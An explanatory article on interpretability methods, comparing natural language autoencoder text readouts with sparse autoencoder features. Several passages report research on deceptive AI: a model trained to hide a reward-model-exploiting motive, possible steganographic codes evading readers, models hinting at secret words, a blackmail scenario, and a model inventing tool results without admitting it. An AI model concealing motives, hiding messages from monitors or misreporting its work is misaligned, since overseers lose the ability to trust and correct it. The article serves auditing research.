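# Explaining a chat model token by token with text readouts and sparse autoencoder features together

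## What is being explained: one activation at one token

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, does arithmetic on them and turns the result back into text. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers in the middle stand for. Researchers now have two quite different tools for describing one of these lists in words. A *natural language autoencoder* produces a short passage of English from it. A *sparse autoencoder* splits it into a few components, each with a short label. Either description might be wrong, and there is no known correct description to compare it with, so researchers may want to run both tools on the same numbers and see whether they agree. How strongly agreement supports the descriptions depends partly on what the numbers contain.

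### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A model processes text as *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each token has a position, t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A sequence of *layers* then revises these vectors, and a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

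Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, write the whole procedure as one nested function:

$$G(x) = D(b_L(\cdots b_2(b_1(E(x)))\cdots))$$

E turns the tokens x into vectors, b₁ to b_L are the layers, and D turns the final vector into probabilities. The test model was GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and represents each token at each layer as a vector of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 2,800 vectors, one for each layer and position, and someone might want to explain any of them.

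The layers don't overwrite these vectors. They add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the vector at position t after layer l is a sum:

$$h_{l,t} = e_t + u_{1,t} + u_{2,t} + \cdots + u_{l,t}$$

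Here e_t is the token's starting vector, and each u is what one layer added at that position. The sum h is the *activation* for one layer and one position. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it.

A person can't tell what an activation vector stores just by looking at its numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of vectors, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different numbers in its residual stream. The architecture gives no special status to any single number in the list. If the vector stores something about dogs, it stores it as a direction, a particular pattern across many of the numbers at once, and the list doesn't show which patterns matter.

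### Why one activation holds more than one token

In a chat model, the activation at the word "rabbit" may be about something other than rabbits. In a model with no layers, it would be about rabbits, because such a model can only guess the next token from the present one, as Elhage and colleagues point out. It can follow "Barack" with "Obama" but can't do much more.

An attention head is a part of a layer that reads information from the residual stream of one token and writes it into the stream of another. In the models discussed here, heads move information only from earlier tokens to later ones. After a few layers, the activation at a token holds a mixture of information about that token and the text before it, but nothing from the text after it, even if that text is already in the prompt.

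The third ingredient is information about the likely continuation. The vector at the last position must contain some of this, since the model uses it to predict the next token. Pal and colleagues asked whether a single vector also contains information about later tokens. One of their examples is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". They took the vector at "in", transplanted it into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", and let the model continue. If the model now produces "New York City", the information must have come from that vector, because the new prompt contains nothing about New York.

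Stock prompts of this kind did not work very well. A ten-token prefix worked better, trained separately for each layer to draw as much information as possible about upcoming tokens from the transplanted vector. With this prefix, the prediction for the token after next matched the model's own more than 48% of the time at the best layers, which were in the middle of the stack. A baseline that guesses from the preceding token alone reached 20.1%.

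The 48% slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Pal and colleagues only tested positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy also varied widely with the model's confidence, from 26% where it put less than 30% probability on its next token to 95% where it put more than 90%. So an activation can hold a good deal of information about upcoming text, but mostly when the model is already fairly confident about the next token.

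Another example comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the text-producing tool. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and whose second line ends in "rabbit". Then they took the activation at the line break between the lines. A line break has almost no content, and its activation can't depend on the second line, which comes after it. Yet the tool's text for this activation repeatedly mentions a rabbit as the probable end of the rhyme. Earlier work at Anthropic had found the same kind of planning in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, using other methods.

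The same text also contains false claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's plain-language account of the method, singles out the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the tool attributed to the prompt but which appears nowhere in it. The false quotation is in the same paragraph as the rabbit, which is a real finding, and has the same confident tone.

### Where to look in a chat

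The models that most people use are *instruction-tuned*. Their developers first train them to continue a vast amount of ordinary text, then train them further on conversations so that they follow requests. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, stresses that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens. A *chat template* turns the sequence into a chat by wrapping each message, in a fixed format, in special tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn begins and ends.

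Templates differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different markers even though they share a base model. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* explains that Gemma 4 uses different markers from earlier Gemma models and adds a separate role for system instructions. A model given the wrong markers performs drastically worse, according to Hugging Face. Anyone who studies its activations under those conditions is studying the model outside its intended use.

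In an invented chat, a user types "My dog ate some grapes. Is that bad?" and the model answers "Yes, call your vet right away." Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the template for the older Gemma models, which adds text around the user's two sentences. This template puts a marker that opens a turn, the word "user" and a line break before the message, and a marker that closes the turn and another line break after it. It then opens a second turn with the same opening marker, the word "model" and a line break, which cue the model to answer. Without this cue, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

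Every one of these tokens has an activation, and they make for very different objects of study:

- At "grapes", the activation can hold the dog and the eating, but nothing of "Is that bad?", which comes later.
- At the marker that closes the user's turn, the entire message is available.
- At the line break after "model", the message is complete, the model is about to answer, and no word of the answer exists yet.
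- At "vet", the activation can also draw on the part of the answer that the model has already written.

The last token before the answer is a popular choice. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which analyses how safety and language identity are entangled inside models, takes its activations there on the grounds that this vector summarises the context so far and directly shapes the next token. "Summarises" may be too strong, since nothing forces a model to collect information from the whole context in one vector, but the last token is still a sensible place to start.

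Some of the most interesting material appears at tokens that a reader would skip. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to do whatever it expects a reward model (the program that scores answers during training) to score highly, and to conceal this motive. For nine prompts, including a request for a three-ingredient omelette recipe, they generated text from the activation at the control token that introduces the assistant's turn. The text included terms related to the hidden motive, and sometimes the name of the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about reward models' biases.

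That result came from a layer just before the middle of the model. When the researchers used a layer two-thirds of the way up, the text still mentioned particular biases, but the terms about reward models were gone. A report of what a tool found therefore needs to name the layer as well as the token, because a finding at one layer can be absent at another.

### Two readouts of one activation

A *readout* is a description, in a form that people can read, of a single activation.

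A *text readout* is a free-form English description of an activation. Today it mostly comes from a natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models trained together to turn an activation into text and the text back into the activation. The model that writes the text, the *verbalizer*, receives one activation and a fixed instruction to describe it, but not the chat. If its text correctly mentions a dog, that detail came from the activation or a lucky guess. Each autoencoder is specific to one location in one model. For example, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* is a verbalizer for the residual stream as it leaves block 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, according to its model card.

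A *feature readout* is a list. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation with only a few of them. In the notation of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), written out term by term:

$$h \approx x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \cdots + x_n w_n$$

Each w is a direction in the dictionary, each x is its strength on this token, and nearly all strengths are zero. A direction together with its strength is a *feature*. The feature readout lists the features with nonzero strength, with their labels.

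Feature labels are terse and come from outside the model, usually from another language model that has looked at text on which the feature is active. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is a public web tool that produces text readouts for two open models, including Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT at layer 41. The site also hosts feature dictionaries for Gemma. One feature at layer 41 is labelled "concept definitions" and has a listed density of 0.024%, so it is active on roughly one token in 4,000. Another feature, at layer 53, has two labels for the same direction, produced by two labelling methods. One is "public model availability", and the other is a longer description of mentions of Gemma being open and widely available.

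A *dual readout* is a text readout and a feature readout of the same activation, at the same layer and position. Here is one for the chat about the dog, at the line break just before the answer. **The whole example is invented**, including the labels and strengths. Its text has two paragraphs on the wider context and a last one on the token itself, a pattern that Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, noticed in readouts from the released models.

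Invented text readout:

> Pet health question from a worried owner whose small terrier has eaten something toxic, likely grapes or raisins.
>
> Urgent advice format: the reply probably confirms the danger, mentions kidney damage and recommends a veterinarian.
>
> Final token is a line break that opens the assistant's turn, with "Yes" or "Grapes" expected next.

Invented feature readout:

| Label | Strength |
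|---|---|
| start of assistant reply | 63 |
| pets and veterinary care | 41 |
| poisoning and toxic substances | 29 |
| cautious medical advice | 12 |

The text readout and the feature list both include the sick pet, the poison and the beginning of a reply. The terrier is false, because the user never mentioned a breed. The source of the kidney damage is less clear. Grapes can damage a dog's kidneys, but the chat doesn't mention this and no listed feature corresponds to it. The activation may hold that fact, or the verbalizer may have supplied it, since it is itself a language model trained on plenty of text about dogs and grapes. The label "poisoning and toxic substances" is so broad that it would have matched the text just as well if the dog had eaten chocolate.

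Even if the two readouts of an activation matched perfectly, this might show only that the activation contains information about a poisoned dog, or it might also show that the model is using this information to compose its answer. It's also possible that the two tools, which both learned to rebuild activations, have merely picked up the same associations between vectors and words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a version of this concern about the text readout alone, arguing that a text from which one can rebuild the activation must contain enough information to do so, but that this doesn't make it a true account of what the activation does. A second readout helps only if it can catch errors that the first would miss.

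## How a model is trained to describe an activation in words

A text readout's typical mistakes come from how researchers train it. Nobody has correct descriptions for a verbalizer to learn from, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it by having a *reconstructor* turn its text back into a vector. The text counts as good if this vector is close to the original activation. The verbalizer and reconstructor together make up a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and both start as modified copies of the *target model*, the model whose activations the researchers want to explain.

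### From the vector to a text

A token's *embedding* is its vector before any layer changes it. The verbalizer's fixed prompt describes the model as "a meticulous AI researcher", asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector, and has a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, and the verbalizer then runs like any other language model.

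The activation has to be the right size for this to work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale it to a fixed length, α, which in the open models is much larger than the length of a typical embedding. Their rule of thumb is to set α near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer. They suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers without much change and so reaches layers that can interpret it, but they haven't studied this carefully.

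As a side effect, the verbalizer never receives the activation's original length, so it can't distinguish two activations that point in the same direction, even if one is ten times longer.

The verbalizer then writes its text one token at a time at *temperature 1*, meaning it draws each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. A second run on the same activation therefore gives a different text. In the invented chat about the dog and the grapes, one run might mention a terrier and the next no breed.

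### From the text back to a vector

The reconstructor also has the target model's architecture, but only up to the layer the activation came from, so it is smaller than the verbalizer. For Gemma-3-27B at layer 41, kitft's *NLA Models* lists a verbalizer with 27 billion parameters and a reconstructor with 19 billion.

The verbalizer's text goes into another fixed prompt, which begins "Summary of the following text". The reconstructor processes this prompt and ends up with an activation x at the last token. A learned *affine map*, which multiplies x by a matrix and adds a constant vector, turns it into the reconstruction:

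$$\hat{h} = Wx + b$$

The map is there because the target model produced the original activation h partway through a chat or a web page, whereas the reconstructor produced x while reading a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes the two vectors as lying in different regions of the same space, with the map carrying one region into the other.

The reconstructor never receives the original prompt or the activation. If the reconstruction points towards sick dogs in particular, that information must have come from the text, whether stated openly or disguised.

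### What a reconstruction score means

The training objective is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations and texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report it as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error from always guessing the mean regardless of the text, so this strategy gets an FVE of 0, while perfect reconstruction gets 1.

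The arithmetic is simple when both vectors have length 1. The squared distance then depends only on the angle θ between them:

$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\cos\theta = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

Suppose the cosine is 0.85 for every activation. The squared error is then 2 − 1.70 = 0.30. If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.60, the FVE is 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. The same reconstructions can therefore seem excellent when measured by cosine and mediocre when measured by FVE.

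The two numbers give such different impressions because activations already resemble one another. For vectors of length 1, the error from guessing the mean equals $1 - \lVert\bar{h}\rVert^2$. An error of 0.60 therefore means the mean vector has length of about 0.63, and any vector pointing along it would have an average cosine of 0.63 with the activations. FVE measures only the improvement over guessing the mean. An FVE of 0.7 in the same example requires a squared error of 0.18, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.91.

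The choice of baseline also affects the score. Scaling the mean to length 1 before using it as the guess would raise the baseline error to about 0.74, and the same reconstructions would score 0.59 instead of 0.5. The model card of *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, an independent attempt at an NLA for a Gemma 4 model, includes a warning that another baseline would add about ten percentage points to its FVE. People should be careful about ranking NLAs by FVE unless they know the scores use the same definition and similar text.

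### A warm start, then reinforcement learning

An unmodified copy of the target model responds with nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*, a round of supervised training on example texts.

Each training example starts with a snippet of text, cut off at a random point, and the activation at its last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read the snippet and wrote a short analysis. The verbalizer learned to produce this analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the analysis. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is usually around 0.3 to 0.4.

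Claude is instructed to name the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next, which is slightly different from summarizing the text. The last feature must describe the very end of the text. In one example, a passage of Korean history breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude notes in its last item that the name "Joseon Dynasty" needs completing. Lin and Chanin observe that released readouts end with a paragraph on the final token, as one would expect from this training.

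Claude is given only the text, not the activation, so at this stage the verbalizer is learning to guess what Claude would write about a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and must introduce unknown biases. To limit these, they used mostly ordinary text and few chats, since ordinary text involves no assistant whose thoughts Claude might try to guess. Ordinary text made up roughly 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs. The NLAs for open models were trained on more conversations in the next stage, where chat data made up half of the mix.

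In that stage, the two halves train on each other's output. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch of activations and have the verbalizer write a group of texts for each one.
2. Adjust the reconstructor slightly, so that its vectors for these texts come closer to the originals.
3. Adjust the verbalizer slightly, so that texts with a low reconstruction error become more probable.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs *reinforcement learning* (training by reward) because it samples its words at random, and the reconstruction error can't be propagated back through random sampling as it could through a continuous calculation. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several outputs for the same input.

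In an invented example, the verbalizer writes four texts about the activation just before the answer on grapes, with squared errors of 0.26, 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38. The average is 0.32. GRPO makes the first two texts more probable and the last two less probable, with a stronger push for those further from the average. The reward applies to the whole text, so if the text with an error of 0.26 mentions the imaginary terrier, the terrier becomes more probable along with whatever made the text useful. The rate of false claims about the prompt stayed roughly flat during training, so training over many batches did not seem to make such details less common.

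Nothing in this reward requires readable English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when the verbalizer's word probabilities drift too far from where they stood after the warm start. The size of the drift is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\text{objective} = \text{reward} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{verbalizer now} \,\Vert\, \text{verbalizer after warm start})$$

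A larger β keeps the prose closer to Claude's style but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. In practice, the reward is the negative logarithm of the error. The logarithm is left over from early experiments in which a few enormous activations in Gemma distorted training. In informal tests, dropping it seemed to slow training but produce better writing at the same FVE.

FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluate end up between 0.6 and 0.8. NLAs for open models reach similar values. kitft's pair for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, part of the paper's release, has an FVE of 0.752 on its training mix. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that the FVE of an independently trained NLA for a newer Qwen model rose from 0.53 to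 about 0.78 over 800 steps.

### Whether the texts improve as well

A better reconstruction is only useful to a reader if the texts also become more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five kinds of input for which they could say beforehand what the activation should contain. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe one of these tests in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. It uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking one option in each. The square always marks a correct answer in some transcripts and always a wrong one in others, and a good readout should report which.

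Scores on all five tests rose during training for the NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%. This NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but did best on four of the five tests. The target models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but this result is a reason not to treat FVE as a general measure of readout quality.

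Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a language model with access to the whole prompt would probably do very well on all five tests. The tests are good for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that an NLA is needed to find these things out. The quality of the writing declined steadily, which isn't surprising, since nothing in the reward favours good prose.

### Looking for a private code

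Two networks that train together might develop a code that hides information in innocent-looking text, which is called *steganography*. For instance, the verbalizer could learn to begin with the word "Urgent" whenever the activation had some property unrelated to urgency, and the reconstructor could learn to decode it. FVE would go up, but the text would mislead anyone who read it as English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts carried a code that depended on exact wording or order. They paraphrased the texts, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should break such a code and make FVE collapse. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow as training went on.

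Rewriting the text to make it coherent, which meant removing contradictory claims, also did substantial damage, as did compressing it to two or three sentences. Both changes remove information, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't take the damage as clear evidence of a code, which seems fair. The first result is still a bit odd, because at least one of two contradictory claims must be false, yet the reconstructor may do worse without the pair. Perhaps several wrong guesses on one theme identify the theme better than a single guess would.

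These tests are good evidence that the information lies mostly in what the texts mean, but they can't rule out a code that works through meaning. If the verbalizer regularly wrote "terrier" for any small animal in distress, translating the word into French would preserve that information, but the reader would still form a false belief about the dog.

The lack of a code also seems to depend on how training begins. In some early runs without the warm start, the texts became garbled while FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLAs would probably produce such texts even with the warm start if they were optimized hard enough.

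If the verbalizer could work out the original prompt, it could also make reconstruction easy by quoting the prompt verbatim, but the reader would learn nothing new. NLAs do sometimes quote sentences from the prompt. During the main training runs, the verbalizer couldn't copy many of the prompts in full because its texts had to stay below 500 tokens and those prompts were longer. That limit doesn't prevent full copying of a short chat, and the two sentences about the dog would easily fit into a readout.

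### Tools that answer a question instead

An NLA's prompt contains no specific question, but some other tools take an activation together with a question about it. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced this task as *LatentQA* and trained a model to do it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models they call *activation oracles* for the same task on much more varied data, hoping that the models could then answer almost any question.

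The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, one or more placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The activation v enters after the first stage of processing, at layer 1, where the software adds it to the vector h already at the placeholder's position:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The fraction scales v to length 1, and the factor in front makes it as long as h. An NLA replaces the placeholder's embedding altogether. Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacement, but it made the activations grow excessively during training.

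An oracle learns from questions with known answers. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Some concern hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, or requests to predict the tokens just before or after the activation. The researchers then tested the oracles on something very different from the training examples: 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt. Their oracle named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Oracles were the best method on three of four auditing tasks.

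Training an oracle requires examples with known answers, and these exist for only some of what an activation might contain. An NLA doesn't need known answers, so it can learn from any text. It can also mention things nobody thought to ask about. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA over one such prompt, the readouts mentioned Russian long before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the one obvious cue. This led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. It's hard to think of a question that would have led an oracle to the same discovery.

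A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the model takes the user for a Russian speaker, "yes" is an easy guess, whatever the activation contains. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about the assistant's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated, made-up explanation involving memorable brand names. If an NLA mentions Russian, that is better evidence, because nothing in its instructions suggested Russian.

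The drawback is that the reader can't choose the topic, because a text has limited room and training favours whatever helps most with reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in a test where Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. In some transcripts, Claude wrote openly that the situation might be a test. They took readouts at 50 random tokens per transcript, and these mentioned the suspicion less often than Claude's own words did. Even the readouts for tokens right next to that remark didn't mention it. If a text readout doesn't mention something, that is weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

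Despite their name, Chalnev's *cycle-consistent activation oracles* are a kind of NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently arrived at the same basic design, with a verbalizer and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their version differs in details, runs on much larger models and also serves as an auditing tool. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts that in Chalnev's experiments, a text was enough to pick out its activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But *linear probes*, simple classifiers that work directly on the activation, were better than the texts at classifying the same activations. A text can therefore be distinctive enough to identify its activation and still omit or garble a simple fact about it.

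A verbalizer can be built from a different model than the one whose activations it reads. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) presents a verbalizer that is trained to favor accurate texts over inaccurate ones and also works without a question. One version, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, read larger models' activations better than verbalizers built from those models did.

### Tests closer to a real audit

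Developers use NLAs to audit models before release, and an auditor usually wants to know more than what the prompt was about. Bazzani and Mossing (who also worked on the original NLA paper) built tests of whether NLAs provide that extra information. They trained their NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA can reveal something the model has picked up but can't report. They gave Qwen blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They phrased each question in 32 ways. Qwen answered either from the document itself or from text readouts taken at a few positions in it. With almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from the readouts than from the document. Apparently Qwen's activations contain clues about the author that Qwen doesn't use when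 asked directly, though the verbalizer may have added some inferences of its own. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so these tests only work for models of about Qwen's ability.

Another test checks whether the readout reveals why Qwen made a mistake. Qwen gets 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen picks the marked answer but gets the question right when the mark is missing, the mark caused the mistake. If it gives the same wrong answer either way, the mark made no difference. A judge model has to use the readout at the last square to tell which case occurred. This is harder than the earlier test with squares because the answer depends on what Qwen would have done without the mark, which no reader could find in the prompt.

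Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Readouts sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the activation encodes that the result is fake. Similar phrases appeared in the readouts for about 1% of honest transcripts. Because the results varied so much between training runs, Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

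The researchers used these tests and several simpler ones to follow twelve training runs of 500 steps each. All the scores they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 steps. Later, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and at naming concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. But they got worse at identifying a book's period and at mentioning a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even while reconstruction continued to improve.

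One possible reason is that space in the description is limited, so longer training replaces details that may matter a great deal to an auditor, such as a maths technique, with ones that improve the reconstruction more. Scores on misleading hints and on bloggers' ages hardly changed after the first 100 steps, whatever Bazzani and Mossing tried. They suspect that the activations hold little of this information. In any case, an NLA with a higher FVE isn't necessarily the better choice, so early checkpoints are worth keeping.

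### Wider inputs and fewer false claims

An ordinary NLA can miss information at other layers. On six of the models with a secret word, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA revealed the word more reliably when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer, although it was trained only on layer 24. So they built a version that receives 28 activations for the same token, one from each of layers 8 to 35, but still has to reconstruct only the one from layer 24. This version was more sensitive to information from early layers and did about as well as the original, or better, on the other tests.

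They then added a summary of the earlier tokens, which is an average of their layer-24 activations, with weights that the NLA learns. This helped with the period of a book and made little difference elsewhere. A simpler version receives the activations of 12 consecutive tokens directly, but it drifted towards copying the document. Its texts repeated on average 11.2 consecutive tokens from the document, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA.

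These extensions may be more useful for auditing than for a dual readout. If the text draws on 28 layers and all the earlier tokens, while the features come from a single activation at layer 24, the two no longer describe the same thing. The text could mention something true that the features miss only because the information came from layer 10.

Bazzani and Mossing's method for reducing false claims doesn't have this problem. After the main training, they trained for 50 more steps, in which a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each text from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The judge checked claims about the document against the document, and claims about what would come next against four continuations that Qwen wrote. These scores accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the document became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was a drop in sensitivity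 to injected concepts.

Timing mattered, because the NLA learned to be vague when Bazzani and Mossing punished false claims from the start. One of their examples is an announcement from a Korean language programme that offers Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly places the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA with supervision throughout produces a description of an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" at what is probably a university. This is correct but nearly as broad as a feature label, and a text readout is supposed to be more specific.

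The judge can only check claims about the document and its continuation, so it neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones an auditor most wants to trust. A verbalizer that stops inventing details about the document, such as universities, may also stop inventing motives for the model, but this training doesn't test for that.

### The cost of a text for every token

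For each text readout, a full language model must write several hundred tokens, about 500 in the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A readout at every token of a 200-token chat, at a single layer, therefore takes about 100,000 generated tokens. A 10,000-token transcript takes about five million, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for transcripts beyond roughly this length. Running an NLA on every token while a model is in training is not feasible. People without their own hardware can use Neuronpedia's API, which by default allows 120 requests an hour with up to 16 tokens each, or at most 1,920 readouts an hour.

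Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B, which raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71, took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Karvonen and colleagues used 90 chip-hours on the H200, a somewhat newer chip, to train an activation oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters.

To save money, Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and producing one text per group. How well this works depends on how widely the model spreads the information. Signs of an invented result run through the false passage, so averaging made them easier to find, as long as the group was no longer than the passage. The secret word mostly shows up at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging diluted it. An NLA that also trained on averages of up to 256 tokens handled wide groups better. But an average doesn't show which token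 carried the information. Explaining a particular token still requires its own text, so for a long chat one has to choose a few tokens in advance, such as the line break just before the answer.

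## How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation into labelled features

Feature readouts take far less compute than text readouts, so nobody has to ration them in the same way. For Gemma-3-27B, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 262,000 features needs about 1.4 billion multiplications to check one activation against all of them. A verbalizer built from the same model needs roughly 27 billion for every token of its text. But the SAE outputs only a list of numbered directions, and somebody has to work out what each one stands for. These labels are much less dependable than the splitting itself, which is simple mathematics.

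### From an activation to a list of strengths

For every feature, the encoder stores a vector r and a constant c. It takes the dot product of r and the activation h (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results), then adds c. This gives the feature a score s. A sparsity rule f turns most scores into zeros and the rest into strengths x. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction w and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

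$$s_i = r_i \cdot h + c_i \qquad x_i = f(s_i) \qquad \hat{h} = b + x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \cdots + x_m w_m$$

The number of features, m, is much larger than the number of entries in h. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, includes dictionaries of about 65,000 and 262,000 features for activations of 5,376 numbers. The usual reason for such large dictionaries is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so that the directions overlap. Infinitely many combinations of these directions add up to the same activation, so the sparsity rule has to favour a combination that uses only a few.

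The simplest rule is ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and keeps the others. TopK keeps only the k highest scores on each token. JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold θ, which it learns during training:

$$x_i = s_i \ \text{ if } s_i > \theta_i, \ \text{ otherwise } x_i = 0$$

In the invented chat about the dog and the grapes, six features might have these scores just before the answer: "start of assistant reply" 63, "pets and veterinary care" 41, "poisoning and toxic substances" 29, "cautious medical advice" 12, "fruit" 5 and "contracts" −8. ReLU keeps the first five. TopK with k = 3 keeps the first three. JumpReLU with every threshold at 10 keeps the first four, which are the four in the invented readout earlier. In practice, each rule would also produce a different dictionary, because the rule is applied during training. TopK keeps the same number of features for every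 token, whether it is a comma or the end of a complicated question, while JumpReLU can keep a different number for each token.

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and any thresholds to make this loss small on a great many activations:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(x)$$

S is a penalty for using too many features, and λ sets its weight. With ReLU, S is usually the sum of the strengths, which makes the reported strengths slightly too low. If an activation is exactly 1.5 times a single direction of length 1, the strength x that minimizes (1.5 − x)² + λx is 1.5 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the reported strength is 1.4. The directions also need a fixed length, or training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

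With JumpReLU, S is usually the number of active features, so a strong feature adds no more to S than a weak one and the penalty doesn't shrink the strengths. This number changes only in whole steps and has no useful slope for training, so researchers use an approximate slope near each threshold. TopK needs no penalty because k already fixes the number of active features.

### Two correct readings of the same numbers

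Suppose an activation has only two entries, h = (0.9, 1.2). One dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), and another contains the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both describe the activation perfectly:

$$(0.9,\ 1.2) = 1.5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = 0.9\,(1,\ 0) + 1.2\,(0,\ 1)$$

If the axes stand for "dog" and "poison", the second dictionary describes the activation as two features with strengths 0.9 and 1.2, while the first describes it as a single feature, perhaps "poisoned dog", with strength 1.5. Both descriptions fit the same activation, so the activation alone can't determine which is right.

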